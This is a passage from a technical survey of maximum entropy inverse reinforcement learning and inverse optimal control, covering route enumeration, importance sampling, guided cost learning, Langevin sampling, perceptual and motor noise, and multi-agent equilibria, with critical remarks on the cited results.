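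Kuderer also taught the wheelchair two driving styles by remote control, one slow and close to obstacles and the other faster and farther away. The wheelchair then drove by itself and kept about one metre from the obstacle in the first style and two metres in the second, as in the demonstrations. The difference between the styles carried over to a second environment. This is a useful check on the continuous weights but provides little evidence about the choice of route.

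### Keeping the number of routes manageable

With n people and m obstacles, there are up to

2^(nm + n(n−1)/2)

combinations of passing sides, even without loops. Four people and one pillar give up to 1,024 combinations, and five people and three pillars about 34 million. Not every combination is geometrically possible, but the number still grows exponentially.

Planners have the same problem. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a controller that solves one control problem for each combination of sides on which to pass the obstacles and compares the optimal costs. With four obstacles, it must solve 16 problems at every control step, and the paper uses imitation learning to reduce that work. Because the controller selects only the lowest-cost route, it can ignore the width of each valley.

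Kretzschmar and colleagues reduce the number of homotopy classes to consider in two steps. For fixed obstacles, they draw a Voronoi diagram, the set of points that are equally far from their two nearest obstacles. Its lines run through the middle of every gap and meet at branching points. These points become the nodes of a small graph in which each path without loops corresponds to one homotopy class. The graph grows only in proportion to the number of obstacles, and a standard search finds the k shortest paths for each person.

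The second step deals with encounters between people. It combines the individual paths and looks for pairs of people who come close to each other. For each pair, it adds a version in which they pass on the other side, and it repeats this until no collisions remain. Kuderer's version can also stop at a maximum number of classes, and it resolves the earliest collisions first because a robot needs to react to those soonest. The first step can still produce many combinations, since three paths for each of four people give 81.

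Discarding classes removes their share of Z. If they held 10% of the probability, the probability of every remaining class comes out about 11% too high. Kretzschmar and colleagues argue that a few classes usually hold most of the probability. That is plausible in a corridor, but the shortest paths may not include the best ones if people prefer a long, open route to a short, crowded one.

Omitting a class from the list does more harm during fitting if one of the demonstrations belongs to it. The weights may then diverge, as they do when every sampled trajectory has a higher cost than its demonstration. The list should therefore include the class of every demonstration.

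### Learning on a graph of arm postures

A Voronoi diagram works well on a floor plan but not for a seven-joint arm. Byravan and colleagues instead build a graph of random arm postures, like the one in Monfort's waypoint method, and learn the cost function on it. They divide the straight line between the start and goal postures into 21 points and sample postures around each one, with more samples and a wider spread near the middle. They then connect each of the 210,000 postures to its 15 nearest neighbours.

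The demonstrations don't lie on the graph, so a modified shortest-path search finds the sequence of nodes closest to each one. The discrete maximum entropy method then learns the weights, with Z summed over all paths through the graph, including very different ways around the objects. The method also works with features that have no derivatives. It uses about 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether the hand is above a laptop or whether its tilt falls within a certain range.

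Paths on the graph are too jagged for an arm to follow, so a local optimiser smooths them by minimising the learned cost plus a penalty on acceleration. The optimiser can start from the lowest-cost path, or it can start from 25 sampled paths and the robot uses the best result.

Four people gave about 50 demonstrations for each task by moving the robot's arm by hand. In the hardest task, the robot had to carry a cup upright without passing over electronic devices. The table shows the results on scenes outside the training data.

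| Method | Path points in collision | Average tilt | Path points above a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.7% | 7.4° | 2.1% |
| Obstacle-avoiding planner, no learned cost | 12.9% | 18.2° | 17.3% |
| Cheapest graph path | 12.8% | 9.9° | 11.1% |
| Optimiser started from the cheapest graph path | 6.1% | 5.4° | 4.3% |
| Optimiser started from random paths | 4.5% | 5.5° | 3.1% |
| Optimiser started from sampled graph paths | 4.0% | 5.3° | 1.2% |

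Several starting paths worked better than one, but random starting paths did almost as well as those from the graph. The graph therefore seems to matter more for learning the cost than for using it. The robot also held the cup more upright than the people did, probably because an optimiser removes the scatter in the demonstrations, which is also the likely reason the learned helicopter controller outperformed its demonstrator.

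Byravan and colleagues also tried to learn the cost function without the graph, by matching the features of locally optimised trajectories. This failed to converge from a straight-line start and from several random starts. It failed even when it began with the weights from the graph. The most-likely-trajectory shortcut would probably fail this way among many obstacles, because its predicted features jump whenever a different route becomes the one with the lowest cost. Byravan and colleagues expect similar trouble with the local likelihood of Levine and Koltun, but they did not test it. That method never computes an optimal trajectory during fitting, so it can't fail in quite the same way.

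The graph has its own bias toward densely sampled regions, which contain more paths and so get more probability at equal cost. Sample density thus has the same effect as the valley's width in the Gaussian mixture, but it depends on the sampling rule rather than on the cost. Because most samples lie near the straight line, a demonstration that makes a wide detour may have no close match in the graph. Each new task also needs a new graph.

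*GoIRL* (2025) divides the work similarly to predict several possible futures for a moving agent. It converts recorded trajectories into sequences of cells on a two-dimensional grid and learns a neural-network cost with the maximum entropy method. The resulting policy generates several coarse plans, which guide the generation of continuous trajectories. The grid is feasible because it covers only two position coordinates and omits velocity. Without velocity, the learned cost can describe where an agent prefers to go but not how smoothly it prefers to move.

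## Sampling from the cost model during training

Trajectories with low cost under the current weights contribute most to Z, and which trajectories these are changes during training. A local expansion misses any that lie far from the demonstrations, and a fixed set of samples may also miss some. The alternative is to keep drawing new trajectories during training from a distribution that is updated as the cost changes.

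### Z as a weighted average

Let q be a distribution over trajectories that we can sample from and whose density we can compute. This is the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral gives

Z = ∫ [exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)] q(τ) dτ ≈ (1/M) Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ),

where τ₁ to τ_M are draws from q. The expected features are the weighted average Σ wⱼf(τⱼ) / Σ wⱼ. Both estimates approach the true values as M grows, as long as q is positive wherever exp(−c) is. If q were proportional to exp(−c), every weight would equal Z and one sample would be enough to compute it. But that q is the model itself, which is what we don't yet know how to sample from.

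A poor proposal can make the estimate depend on a single sample. Suppose one control has cost θu² with θ = 0.5, so u has variance 1 and Z is 2.51. The proposal is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is half as wide as it should be. Five draws might look like this:

| Sample u | Weight | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 3% |
| −0.3 | 1.43 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 1.59 | 4% |
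| −0.6 | 2.15 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 36.6 | 85% |

The first four samples give estimates of 1.6 for Z and 0.18 for the average of u². Adding the fifth raises these estimates to 8.6 and 1.94. If the demonstrated average is 1, the weight θ is already correct and its gradient should be zero. The estimated gradient is −0.82 with four samples and +0.94 with five, so the fifth sample reverses the direction of the update.

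A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 1.4 for these five draws. More draws don't reliably help. When a Gaussian proposal has less than half the model's variance, the importance weights have infinite variance. A proposal that is too wide is safer, but small errors compound across dimensions. If the proposal is 20% too wide in each of 200 directions, it takes about 18,000 draws to match one draw from the model.

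Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used importance sampling with a fixed proposal to avoid needing a model of the dynamics. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions and the probabilities of the state changes that follow them. The state changes contribute the same factor to the model and to the proposal, so it cancels in the weight. One can therefore run a known policy on the real system and compute the weights from the action probabilities alone. (This relies on the plain trajectory density, which treats lucky outcomes as choices when the dynamics are random.)

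On a simulated 50 × 50 grid, ten demonstrations and ten randomly generated trajectories were enough to recover a cost close to the true one. Random actions are much less useful on a robot arm, where they almost never produce anything like the demonstrated task.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, made the proposal follow the cost. Their algorithm alternates between three steps:

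1. Run the current controller a few times and add the resulting trajectories to all earlier ones.
2. Update the cost with gradient steps on the importance-sampled likelihood.
3. Fit linear dynamics to the new trajectories at each time step, and use a linear-quadratic recursion to improve the controller under the new cost without moving far from the old controller.

Each controller minimises its expected cost minus its entropy. Among all possible distributions, the one that minimises this objective is exp(−c)/Z, which is also the ideal proposal, so each improvement moves the controller's proposal towards it. However, the controllers produce Gaussian distributions, so they can only approximate exp(−c)/Z closely if it is roughly Gaussian.

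The samples come from several successive controllers, so the weights use the average of the controllers' densities in place of q. This prevents a trajectory that was rare under one controller but common under another from getting a huge weight.

The samples also have to include the demonstrations. Otherwise, a neural network can raise the cost of every sample while keeping the cost of the demonstrations low. The estimated Z then falls towards zero, and the likelihood rises without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently with small batches. The density that produced the demonstrations is unknown, so they approximate it by fitting a single Gaussian to the demonstrations.

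They checked the weights on a simulated point mass with a known trajectory distribution and 40 demonstrations. Over 100 time steps, the learned distribution had a KL divergence (a measure of mismatch) from the true one of 231 with the correct demonstration density and 273 with the fitted Gaussian. The first result is 2.3 per time step, which is not small, although they call it very close. For comparison, two Gaussians of equal width whose means are two standard deviations apart have a divergence of 2.

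Without importance weights, the method recovered roughly the right mean but greatly overestimated the variance, and without the entropy term, the trajectories had no variance. Either variant would therefore give a wrong estimate of how consistent the demonstrator is.

### Keeping a neural network cost smooth

The learned cost has the form ‖Ay + b‖² + w‖u‖², where y is the output of a neural network applied to the state and w is a fixed weight on torque. In the simulated tasks, it had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, which a few dozen demonstrations can't determine. Two penalties restrict how the cost cₜ changes over time:

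Σ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²

Σ max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)²

The first penalty discourages sudden changes in the slope of the cost along both demonstrations and samples. The second applies only to demonstrations and should make the cost fall steadily as the task progresses, but as printed it is zero unless the cost rises by more than one unit in a step. To require the cost to fall, the penalty would need +1 in place of −1.

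The first penalty improved results in all four settings tested, and the second improved them in three. A falling cost suits a task like placing a plate in a rack, but not a repetitive one such as stirring.

### Tests on a peg, a plate and a cup of almonds

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning in simulation on navigating around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a 10 cm deep hole with a seven-joint arm. It generally handled harder tasks than the methods of Boularias and colleagues and of Kalakrishnan and colleagues. Giving the older methods more samples generally didn't help, because all the samples came from the same distribution.

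They then taught a PR2 robot to place a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup that it had to locate with a camera. People provided the demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm. A hand-written cost function for the plate task had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

The table gives success rates. For pouring, these are the share of 15 almonds that reached the cup, averaged over two cup positions. "Joint" refers to the controller learned together with the cost, and "re-optimised" to a new controller trained on the finished cost.

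| Task and cost | Relative entropy method | Guided, joint | Guided, re-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the raw state | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Learning the plate cost took 90 five-second runs, less than eight minutes of robot motion. This was impressive for 2016, but the 34% matters more to anyone who wants the cost itself. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that the costs for complex skills explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost.

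Poor coverage probably explains much of the gap. The network's output is largely arbitrary in regions that neither the demonstrations nor the samples reached, and a new controller may steer into one where the cost happens to be low. During joint training, the same mistake would produce samples in that region, and the next update would raise the cost there.

### Noisy gradient steps

The energy-based method of Xu and colleagues, already compared with the local likelihood on highway traffic, needs no proposal density. It starts from some control sequence u and repeats the update

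u ← u − (δ²/2) ∂c/∂u + δz,

where z is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. This is Langevin dynamics. The gradient moves the controls towards lower cost, and the noise keeps them spread out. With many small steps, u becomes approximately a draw from exp(−c)/Z. Every draw then counts equally in the average, so none can dominate it. The update needs first derivatives of the cost and the dynamics but no Hessian.

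Xu and colleagues used 64 steps and chose δ = 0.1 after comparing several step sizes. A short run can distort the fitted weights. For a single control u with cost θu² and θ = 1, the true variance is 0.5, but 64 steps starting from u = 0 give a variance of only 0.36. Fitting lowers θ to make up for this, so a demonstrator whose true weight is 1 gets a fitted weight of 0.41. With eight steps, the variance can't exceed 0.08 at any positive weight, so no positive weight can match the demonstrator's variance of 0.5.

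The weights therefore depend partly on the sampler. This may be one reason Xu and colleagues got their best predictions by using the same number and size of steps in testing as in training.

On the Massachusetts highway data, increasing the number of sampling steps from 8 to 64 reduced the average error from 0.746 to 0.636 metres but increased the time for one pass through the data from 40 seconds to about three minutes. With 8 steps, starting from trajectories proposed by a second network reduced the error to 0.672 metres. Replacing the linear cost with a convolutional network reduced the error in predictions three seconds ahead from 0.637 to 0.572 metres, but each pass took about ten minutes.

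### What the optimised version gives up

The optimisation-based variant leaves out the noise and uses gradient descent or iLQR to find a low-cost trajectory. This is the same shortcut of using only the most likely trajectory, so it loses the scatter around the best trajectory and the information about the demonstrator's consistency.

Xu and colleagues also justify the variant as a game over the cost of the optimised trajectory minus the cost of the demonstration. One player chooses the trajectory to lower this difference, and the other chooses the weights to raise it. For a linear cost and a perfect optimiser, the difference is never positive, and it is zero when all the weights are zero. The game therefore doesn't rule out the useless all-zero solution, although stopping after a fixed number of passes can still give useful weights.

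In the traffic tests, Langevin sampling keeps most of its advantage over the Laplace approximation when the noise is removed. For predictions three seconds ahead on the Massachusetts data, the error was 0.637 metres with Langevin sampling, 0.660 with gradient descent without noise, and 0.987 with the Laplace approximation. On NGSIM, iLQR did almost as well as Langevin sampling four seconds ahead. For these predictions, generating trajectories at all seems to matter much more than sampling them from the full distribution. The noise should matter most for the accuracy of the fitted scale, which the tests don't measure.

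### Matching a few steps at a time

Importance weights become more uneven as trajectories get longer, because every extra control adds variation. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore match only K time steps at once. Their sampler is model-predictive path integral control (MPPI), a planner that replans at every step by averaging randomly perturbed plans. At each time step, the algorithm does the following:

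1. Draw control sequences of length K around the current plan and run them in a simulator.
2. Weight each sequence by exp(−state cost/λ), with a correction for the plan it was drawn around.
3. Adjust the cost so that the next K steps of the demonstrations become cheaper relative to the weighted samples.
4. Apply the first control of the weighted average plan and move on by one step.

The same cost function has to account for every stretch, which connects the local results. The simulator can be a black box, but it must be able to restart from any state. The demonstrations need only contain states, because the control cost is fixed at (λ/2)uᵀΣ⁻¹u per step, where Σ is the covariance of the control noise. This fixed cost is the same condition as in path integral control, and it prevents the method from learning how much a person minds effort at one joint compared with another.

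The choice of K matters a lot. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the expert scored 3,222 over 1,000 time steps. The learned controllers scored as follows:

| K | Final score | Simulator steps to exceed 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | never |
| 20 | 3,072 | under 1 million |
| 100 | 3,083 | over 10 million |

A short horizon can also change what the cost means. Suppose K covers a tenth of a second of a reach to the bar. A cost on the hand's final position then affects only the last tenth of a second of the predicted motion. To explain the rest of the reach, the fitted cost must reward progress towards the bar, even if the person only cares about arriving. A planner with a longer horizon might move differently under the same cost. Xu, Gao and Hsu acknowledge that local optimisation may tie the cost to the optimiser used to learn it.

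They also prove that errors grow at most linearly with the task's length T. If the KL divergence is below ε in every stretch, the distribution of visited states differs from the expert's by less than T√(ε/2) in total variation distance. Since this distance can't exceed 1, the bound for a 1,000-step task is informative only if ε is below 0.000002.

The method performed about as well as f-IRL, the strongest competitor, on most of the six simulated tasks without noise. On a car-racing task with camera images as input, it reached 40% of the expert's score, compared with 9% for f-IRL.

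On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the method reached 91% of the expert's score under strong noise, compared with 78% for f-IRL, but these percentages are relative to an expert score that the noise had already reduced from 5,759 to 253. In a separate test, the researchers learned a cost without noise and re-optimised a controller for it under strong noise. This controller reached 15% of the noise-free expert's score, compared with 8% for f-IRL and about 4% for the expert under the same noise.

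### Recent changes to the sampler

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) groups maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrated from generated behaviour and uses its output as a reward. Both methods fit models in which low energy, or cost, means high probability, but they use different models and learn them differently. Several recent methods combine a model-predictive sampler with an objective that avoids estimating the normalising constant Z.

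*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) keeps the MPPI sampler but updates the cost after each new piece of a demonstration. This is difficult with the likelihood because its log Z term combines all the samples inside the logarithm of their average weight. The paper replaces the likelihood with a bound that depends only on the difference in average cost between demonstrations and samples. This removes the importance weights from the gradient, so no single sample can dominate, but it also removes the correction for sampling from the wrong distribution. The bound also requires limits on the cost and the sampling density, and if it is loose, improving it may not improve the likelihood.

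Their updates use second derivatives with respect to the cost's parameters to converge in fewer steps. This can take a lot of memory for large networks. A full curvature matrix for 16,000 parameters has 256 million entries, or about 2 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, combine MPPI with a GAIL-style classifier. The planner uses the learned cost in both training and deployment. They trained it in simulation from a single recorded drive of a small real car, then tested it on the car. Over the best five laps, it averaged 0.17 metres from the recorded path, compared with 0.56 metres for GAIL and 0.37 metres for planning with GAIL's learned cost. Part of the improvement therefore came from planning and part from including the planner in training. The car drove more slowly than in the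 demonstration, at 0.70 metres per second compared with an average of 1.0.

With a planning horizon of ten steps, the method was about 10% faster than GAIL when it refined each plan twice and about 10% slower with five refinements. In the printed formulas, the classifier's output is high for the robot's own behaviour and the reward increases with that output, so the signs are worth checking before implementing the method.

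*FM-IRL* (2025) models the reward and regularises the policy using flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic samples along a continuous path. The method worked in navigation, manipulation and locomotion tests. Flow models can represent several distinct ways of doing a task, unlike the Gaussian controllers of guided cost learning.

Mehrdad and colleagues replace random samples with optimal control solutions, which can be quick to compute. In their simulated Kuka arm test, training took 22 seconds, compared with 51 seconds for the 2011 path integral method and 100 for its 2010 predecessor. But an optimised trajectory has no proposal density, so a sum over such trajectories is not an importance-sampling estimate of Z.

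### Choosing a sampler

The table compares what the methods need in order to generate trajectories. All of them can also use a neural network cost, which requires derivatives with respect to the network's parameters.

| Method | Derivatives along the trajectory | Knowledge of the dynamics | Main coverage problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proposal | None | Runs on the system | New samples repeat the same gaps |
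| Guided cost learning | First and second, of the cost | Runs on the system, with fitted linear models | Controllers stay near one route |
| Langevin sampling | First, of cost and dynamics | Differentiable model | Short runs stay near their start |
| Receding-horizon matching | None | Simulator that restarts from any state | Samples end after K steps |
| MPPI with a classifier | None | Approximate or learned model, plus runs on the system or in simulation | Plans stay near the current one |

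The effective sample size can't detect a region that the proposal misses completely. Suppose two routes around a pillar have the same cost and width, and the proposal matches the model perfectly on the left route but never samples the right one. All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is at its maximum. Yet the estimate of Z is half the true value, and the predicted share of people who pass on the right is 0 instead of 0.5. Repeating the estimate from very different starting trajectories, including one on each known route, is therefore a useful check.

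## Noisy perception, unobserved controls and several agents

The methods described so far mostly assume that the demonstrator knows the exact state, that the researcher knows the controls, and that nothing else in the scene reacts to the demonstrator. These assumptions often don't hold for human demonstrators. For example, someone reaching for a cup in a dim kitchen sees it only roughly, motion capture records the arm's movement but not the commands to the muscles, and another person steps out of the way. A fit that ignores these complications will return biased weights.

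### Acting on an estimate

Chen and Ziebart (2015), in *Predictive Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Systems*, extended the maximum entropy approach to demonstrators who see the state x only through noise. They kept the linear dynamics and quadratic cost and assumed that all noise is Gaussian. In this setting, the demonstrator acts on an estimate x̂. If each observation y is the state plus noise, the best estimator is the Kalman filter, which updates x̂ by

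x̂′ = Ax̂ + Bu + G(y′ − Ax̂ − Bu).

The first two terms predict the next state, and the filter gain G determines how much the new observation corrects that prediction. G is smaller when the observations are less reliable.

The estimate then replaces the state in the policy, which is a Gaussian with mean −Kx̂ and covariance ½S⁻¹. K and S come from the same backward recursion as in the fully observed case. This works because the expected value of xᵀPx is x̂ᵀPx̂ plus a term for the remaining uncertainty, which the control does not affect.

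In the scalar example with all weights equal to 1, the last step corrects half of the error on average, with a variance of 0.25. Suppose the true error has mean 0 and variance 1, and the demonstrator sees it with noise of variance 1. The demonstrator's best estimate is then half the observed error, so the average correction is a quarter of the true error. The perceptual noise also raises the variance of the correction to 0.3125. A researcher who fits the fully observed model will find a final weight of 0.4 and a control weight of 1.2. These weights wrongly imply that the demonstrator penalizes effort three times as much as error, because the model attributes the effects of perceptual noise to the demonstrator's preferences.

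The extra quantity to find is the variance of the perceptual noise, and a single step can't reveal it. These three demonstrators produce exactly the same distribution of corrections for every true error:

| Variance of perceptual noise | Final weight | Control weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 |

Longer movements help because an error in the estimate persists and affects several corrections in a row. Measuring perception separately also helps, as does recording the same task under better and worse viewing conditions.

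The opposite mistake is to attribute the effects of motor noise and movement costs to perceptual uncertainty. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) examines this problem in tasks where people follow a randomly moving target with a computer mouse. An earlier analysis used only a Kalman filter and treated the cursor as a direct readout of the person's estimate. In simulations, it therefore overestimated perceptual uncertainty. Straub and Rothkopf's model adds motor noise, movement costs and possible wrong beliefs about how the target moves. It explained data from three published experiments better than models of perception alone.

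Straub and Rothkopf also compared their estimates with those from a classical test in which people must choose between two stimuli. Their *Correction* (2024) explains that their code multiplied the classical estimates by √2 instead of dividing, so the true ratio of tracking to classical uncertainty is twice the published one. They say their qualitative conclusions still hold, but the two tests agree less well than they first appeared to.

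### When noise grows with the command

If motor noise grows with the command, as it does in people, it can look like a dislike of effort. In the scalar example, let x′ = x + u + κuε, where ε is a standard Gaussian. With final weight q, the expected final cost is

q(x + u)² + qκ²u².

The noise has the same effect on the best control as an extra control weight of qκ². If κ = 0.5 and q = 1, a person who doesn't mind effort will correct only 80% of the error. Fitting a model without this noise would give a control weight of 0.25 instead of 0. We can tell the two explanations apart from the scatter, because this noise makes large movements more variable than small ones and a control weight does not.

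Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, developed an inverse method for linear dynamics and quadratic costs with this noise. Their model also lets perceptual noise grow with the stimulus. It doesn't need recorded controls, because the demonstrator's control is −Kx̂ and can be substituted into the dynamics. The unknown is then the estimate x̂, so the researcher has to maintain a belief about the demonstrator's belief. For each trial setting of the weights, the method works as follows:

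1. Compute the demonstrator's filter and controller. Each now depends on the other, so the method updates them alternately.
2. Predict the next state and the next estimate together, starting from a Gaussian belief about the current estimate.
3. Evaluate the probability of the recorded next state under this prediction.
4. Use the recorded state to update the belief about the estimate, and move on to the next time step.

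Suppose the researcher believes that x̂ has mean 2 and variance 0.5, the control gain is 0.5, and the motor noise has variance 0.125. The predicted movement then has mean −1 and variance 0.25. If the hand moves by −1.5, the person probably thought the error was larger, and the researcher's belief about x̂ shifts to a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25. Predictions for later steps start from this updated belief.

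With signal-dependent noise, the prediction in step 2 contains products of Gaussian variables, so it is not exactly Gaussian. The method approximates it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. If the recordings contain only positions, the researcher tracks a joint belief about the true state and the estimate.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated reaches with one joint and five state variables. They fitted the weights on control, final velocity and final acceleration to 100 trajectories at a time. The root-mean-square error in the logarithms of the weights was 0.027 for the method, 1.766 for a model without signal-dependent noise and 0.702 for a model with constant noise of the correct average size. If these are natural logarithms, the typical errors are about 3%, a factor of six and a factor of two, respectively. The model without signal-dependent noise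 had no realistic noise level, and the constant-noise model used an average that a researcher normally wouldn't know.

The method also recovered the weights well in simulated eye movements and in 2,000 randomly generated problems. When it was applied to position recordings of a monkey reaching for targets, simulations with the fitted weights looked much like the real reaches. The monkey result is weaker evidence, since nobody knows the monkey's true weights and a different combination of cost and noise might match the reaches just as well.

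In these tests, the dynamics and noise levels were given and only the cost was unknown. The method can in principle estimate noise parameters too, but each likelihood evaluation takes about a second for the reaching task, so fitting many parameters is slow. Because the model has no entropy term, its demonstrator performs as well as the noise allows, and the data can determine only the ratios between the cost weights.

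### When the dynamics are also unknown

The researcher can infer less without knowing the dynamics. Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, analyse the case where the demonstrator sees the state perfectly but the researcher observes it with noise. If the task has no fixed end, the researcher can recover at most the combined effect of system and controller, F = A − BK, and only up to a change of state coordinates.

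In the scalar example with no fixed end, F is 0.382 both for a system in which errors persist (A = 1) with a state weight of 1, and for a system in which errors halve on their own (A = 0.5) with a state weight of 0.25 and the same control weight. The researcher therefore can't tell a demonstrator who works hard to correct errors from one who relies more on the system to reduce them.

Geadah and colleagues show that even partial recordings of the controls help. A task with a fixed end time also helps, because the control gain then changes over time and provides several equations instead of one.

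### Separating uncertainty from cost in nonlinear tasks

Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, extended the approach to nonlinear dynamics. They linearise the dynamics, the filter and the controller around each recorded trajectory, so the joint distribution of state and estimate is again Gaussian. This takes one backward pass for the controller and one forward pass for the filter and likelihood, without first finding the optimal trajectory. The linearisation requires controls, so they estimate the ones that best reproduce the recorded states, but they don't treat these estimates as data in the likelihood.

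Their model also allows a maximum entropy policy. Variation can therefore come from perception, motor noise or the demonstrator's inconsistency.

The method was tested on four simulated tasks, with 100 sets of parameters per task and 50 simulated trajectories per set. The unknowns were two cost weights, the motor noise and the perceptual noise. The baseline was a maximum causal entropy method that used the same estimated controls but had no model of perception. The table gives the median relative error of the fitted parameters.

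| Task | With a model of perception | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

The baseline's noise estimates for reaching were poor even with the true controls, so the missing controls were not its only problem. But the comparison favours the new method, since the simulated demonstrators perceived and acted as it assumes. Even so, half of the new method's estimates for the cart were off by more than 41%.

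In a further test, an agent had to reach a target in a room with a light, and its perceptual noise grew with its horizontal distance from the light. Moving could improve its perception, unlike in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case. The agent therefore went towards the light first, away from the target, and approached the target once it knew its own position better. This caution looked like a preference for being near the light, which the agent did not have.

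Straub and colleagues fitted a cost that could include such a preference to 100 of these trajectories. Their method correctly found almost no preference and recovered the level of perceptual noise. The baseline found the right target but attributed the detour to a preference for that side of the room. If the whole room were lit, an agent that only wanted to see better would go straight to the target, while one that preferred that side would still make the detour.

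Perceptual noise affects the average path, but it also causes random errors that are larger in the dark. A preference for light would not explain this pattern of errors, so the data can separate the two if the model correctly describes how the noise varies across the room. The Gaussian approximation would also fail for an agent that thinks it could be in either of two quite different places. With many unknown parameters, different combinations of noise and cost may again fit the data equally well.

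### Several agents

Suppose two people push the same cart, so that x′ = x + u₁ + u₂, and each minimises the squared final error plus their own squared control. If each knows how the other tends to respond, each person's push corrects a third of the error on average and has a variance of 0.25. A researcher who ignores the second person and fits only the first person's pushes will find a final weight of 0.67 and a control weight of 1.33. The first person then seems to mind effort twice as much as error, but is relying on the other to help.

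Muench and colleagues extended the local likelihood of Levine and Koltun to two agents with different costs. The cost of a control for agent 1 is now an average over what agent 2 might do:

J₁(x, u₁) = E[c₁(x, u₁, u₂) + V₁′(x′)], with u₂ drawn from agent 2's policy.

Agent 2 has an equation of the same form, so the two policies have to be found together. If the dynamics are linearised and the costs are expanded to second order around the recorded paths, both policies are Gaussian, and their means solve a set of linear equations at each time step. The likelihood is the product of the densities of both agents' recorded controls.

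The method assumes that each agent knows the other's policy but not its next action. Other approaches assume that a single controller chooses both actions, or that each agent treats the other as an obstacle on a fixed path. To compare them, Muench and colleagues simulated two agents with linear dynamics and the cost

α₁(x₁² + x₂²) + α₂(u₁² + u₂²) + α₃(u₁ + u₂)².

The last term is small when the actions cancel out. A single controller can coordinate the actions to cancel, so it can allow larger deviations as long as they are opposite. The variance of the actions was 1.9 times larger with a single controller than with independent agents, although the average paths were nearly identical. When Muench and colleagues fitted the independent model to data from the single controller, they obtained weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6 instead of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0. Wrongly assuming that the agents acted independently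 therefore roughly halved the weights and made the agents look less consistent than they were.

They also gave the agents different weights and fitted each with the original single-agent method, which treats the other agent as a moving obstacle.

| Agent | Weight | True | Fitted | Fitted/true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position | 0.40 | 0.25 | 62% |
| 1 | Control | 1.50 | 1.03 | 69% |
| 1 | Interaction | 2.50 | 1.95 | 78% |
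| 2 | Position | 0.20 | 0.12 | 61% |
| 2 | Control | 1.00 | 0.72 | 72% |
| 2 | Interaction | 3.00 | 2.05 | 68% |

Rescaling can't fix these errors because the ratios between the weights are also wrong. One likely reason is that the single-agent method assumes each agent knows the other's exact path in advance. Under that assumption, the agents would compensate for each other's random deviations, which they can't do.

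The two-agent method correctly recovered both sets of weights from data simulated with its own model, but Muench and colleagues did not test it on real traffic.

### Which equilibrium?

Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, define a general equilibrium for this kind of noisy interaction, which they call an entropic cost equilibrium. Each agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(−expected cost), given the policies of the other agents. They prove that this is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each agent's cost is reduced by the entropy of its policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can lower its expected cost by changing only its own policy. *MPOGames* (2022) uses the same equilibrium condition.

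Their printed definition leaves the entropy of later steps out of the expected cost, although the proof depends on it. The omission makes no difference in linear-quadratic games, where the entropy is the same in every state, but it can matter in other games.

To fit the weights, Mehr and colleagues compute the equilibrium, compare each agent's expected features with the demonstrated ones, and update one agent at a time. Each update is a gradient step on the likelihood only if the other agents' policies stay fixed. In a game those policies change too, so the fitting problem is no longer guaranteed to be concave, as it is for a single agent with a linear cost. On recorded traffic, the predictions were nearly as accurate as those of an established, hand-designed car-following model.

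For nonlinear problems, both methods find only local solutions. Muench and colleagues point out that an agent might have a much better response far from the recorded path, in which case the result isn't a true Nash equilibrium.

The researcher also has to decide which kind of equilibrium to assume. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers three cases: players who cooperate, players who each commit to a sequence of controls at the start, and players who each follow a rule that reacts to the current state. The choice affects the inferred weights. In the cart example, correcting a third of the error implies equal weights on error and effort at a Nash equilibrium. If the two people instead minimise the sum of their costs, the same behaviour implies twice as much weight on effort as on error.

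### What one equilibrium can reveal

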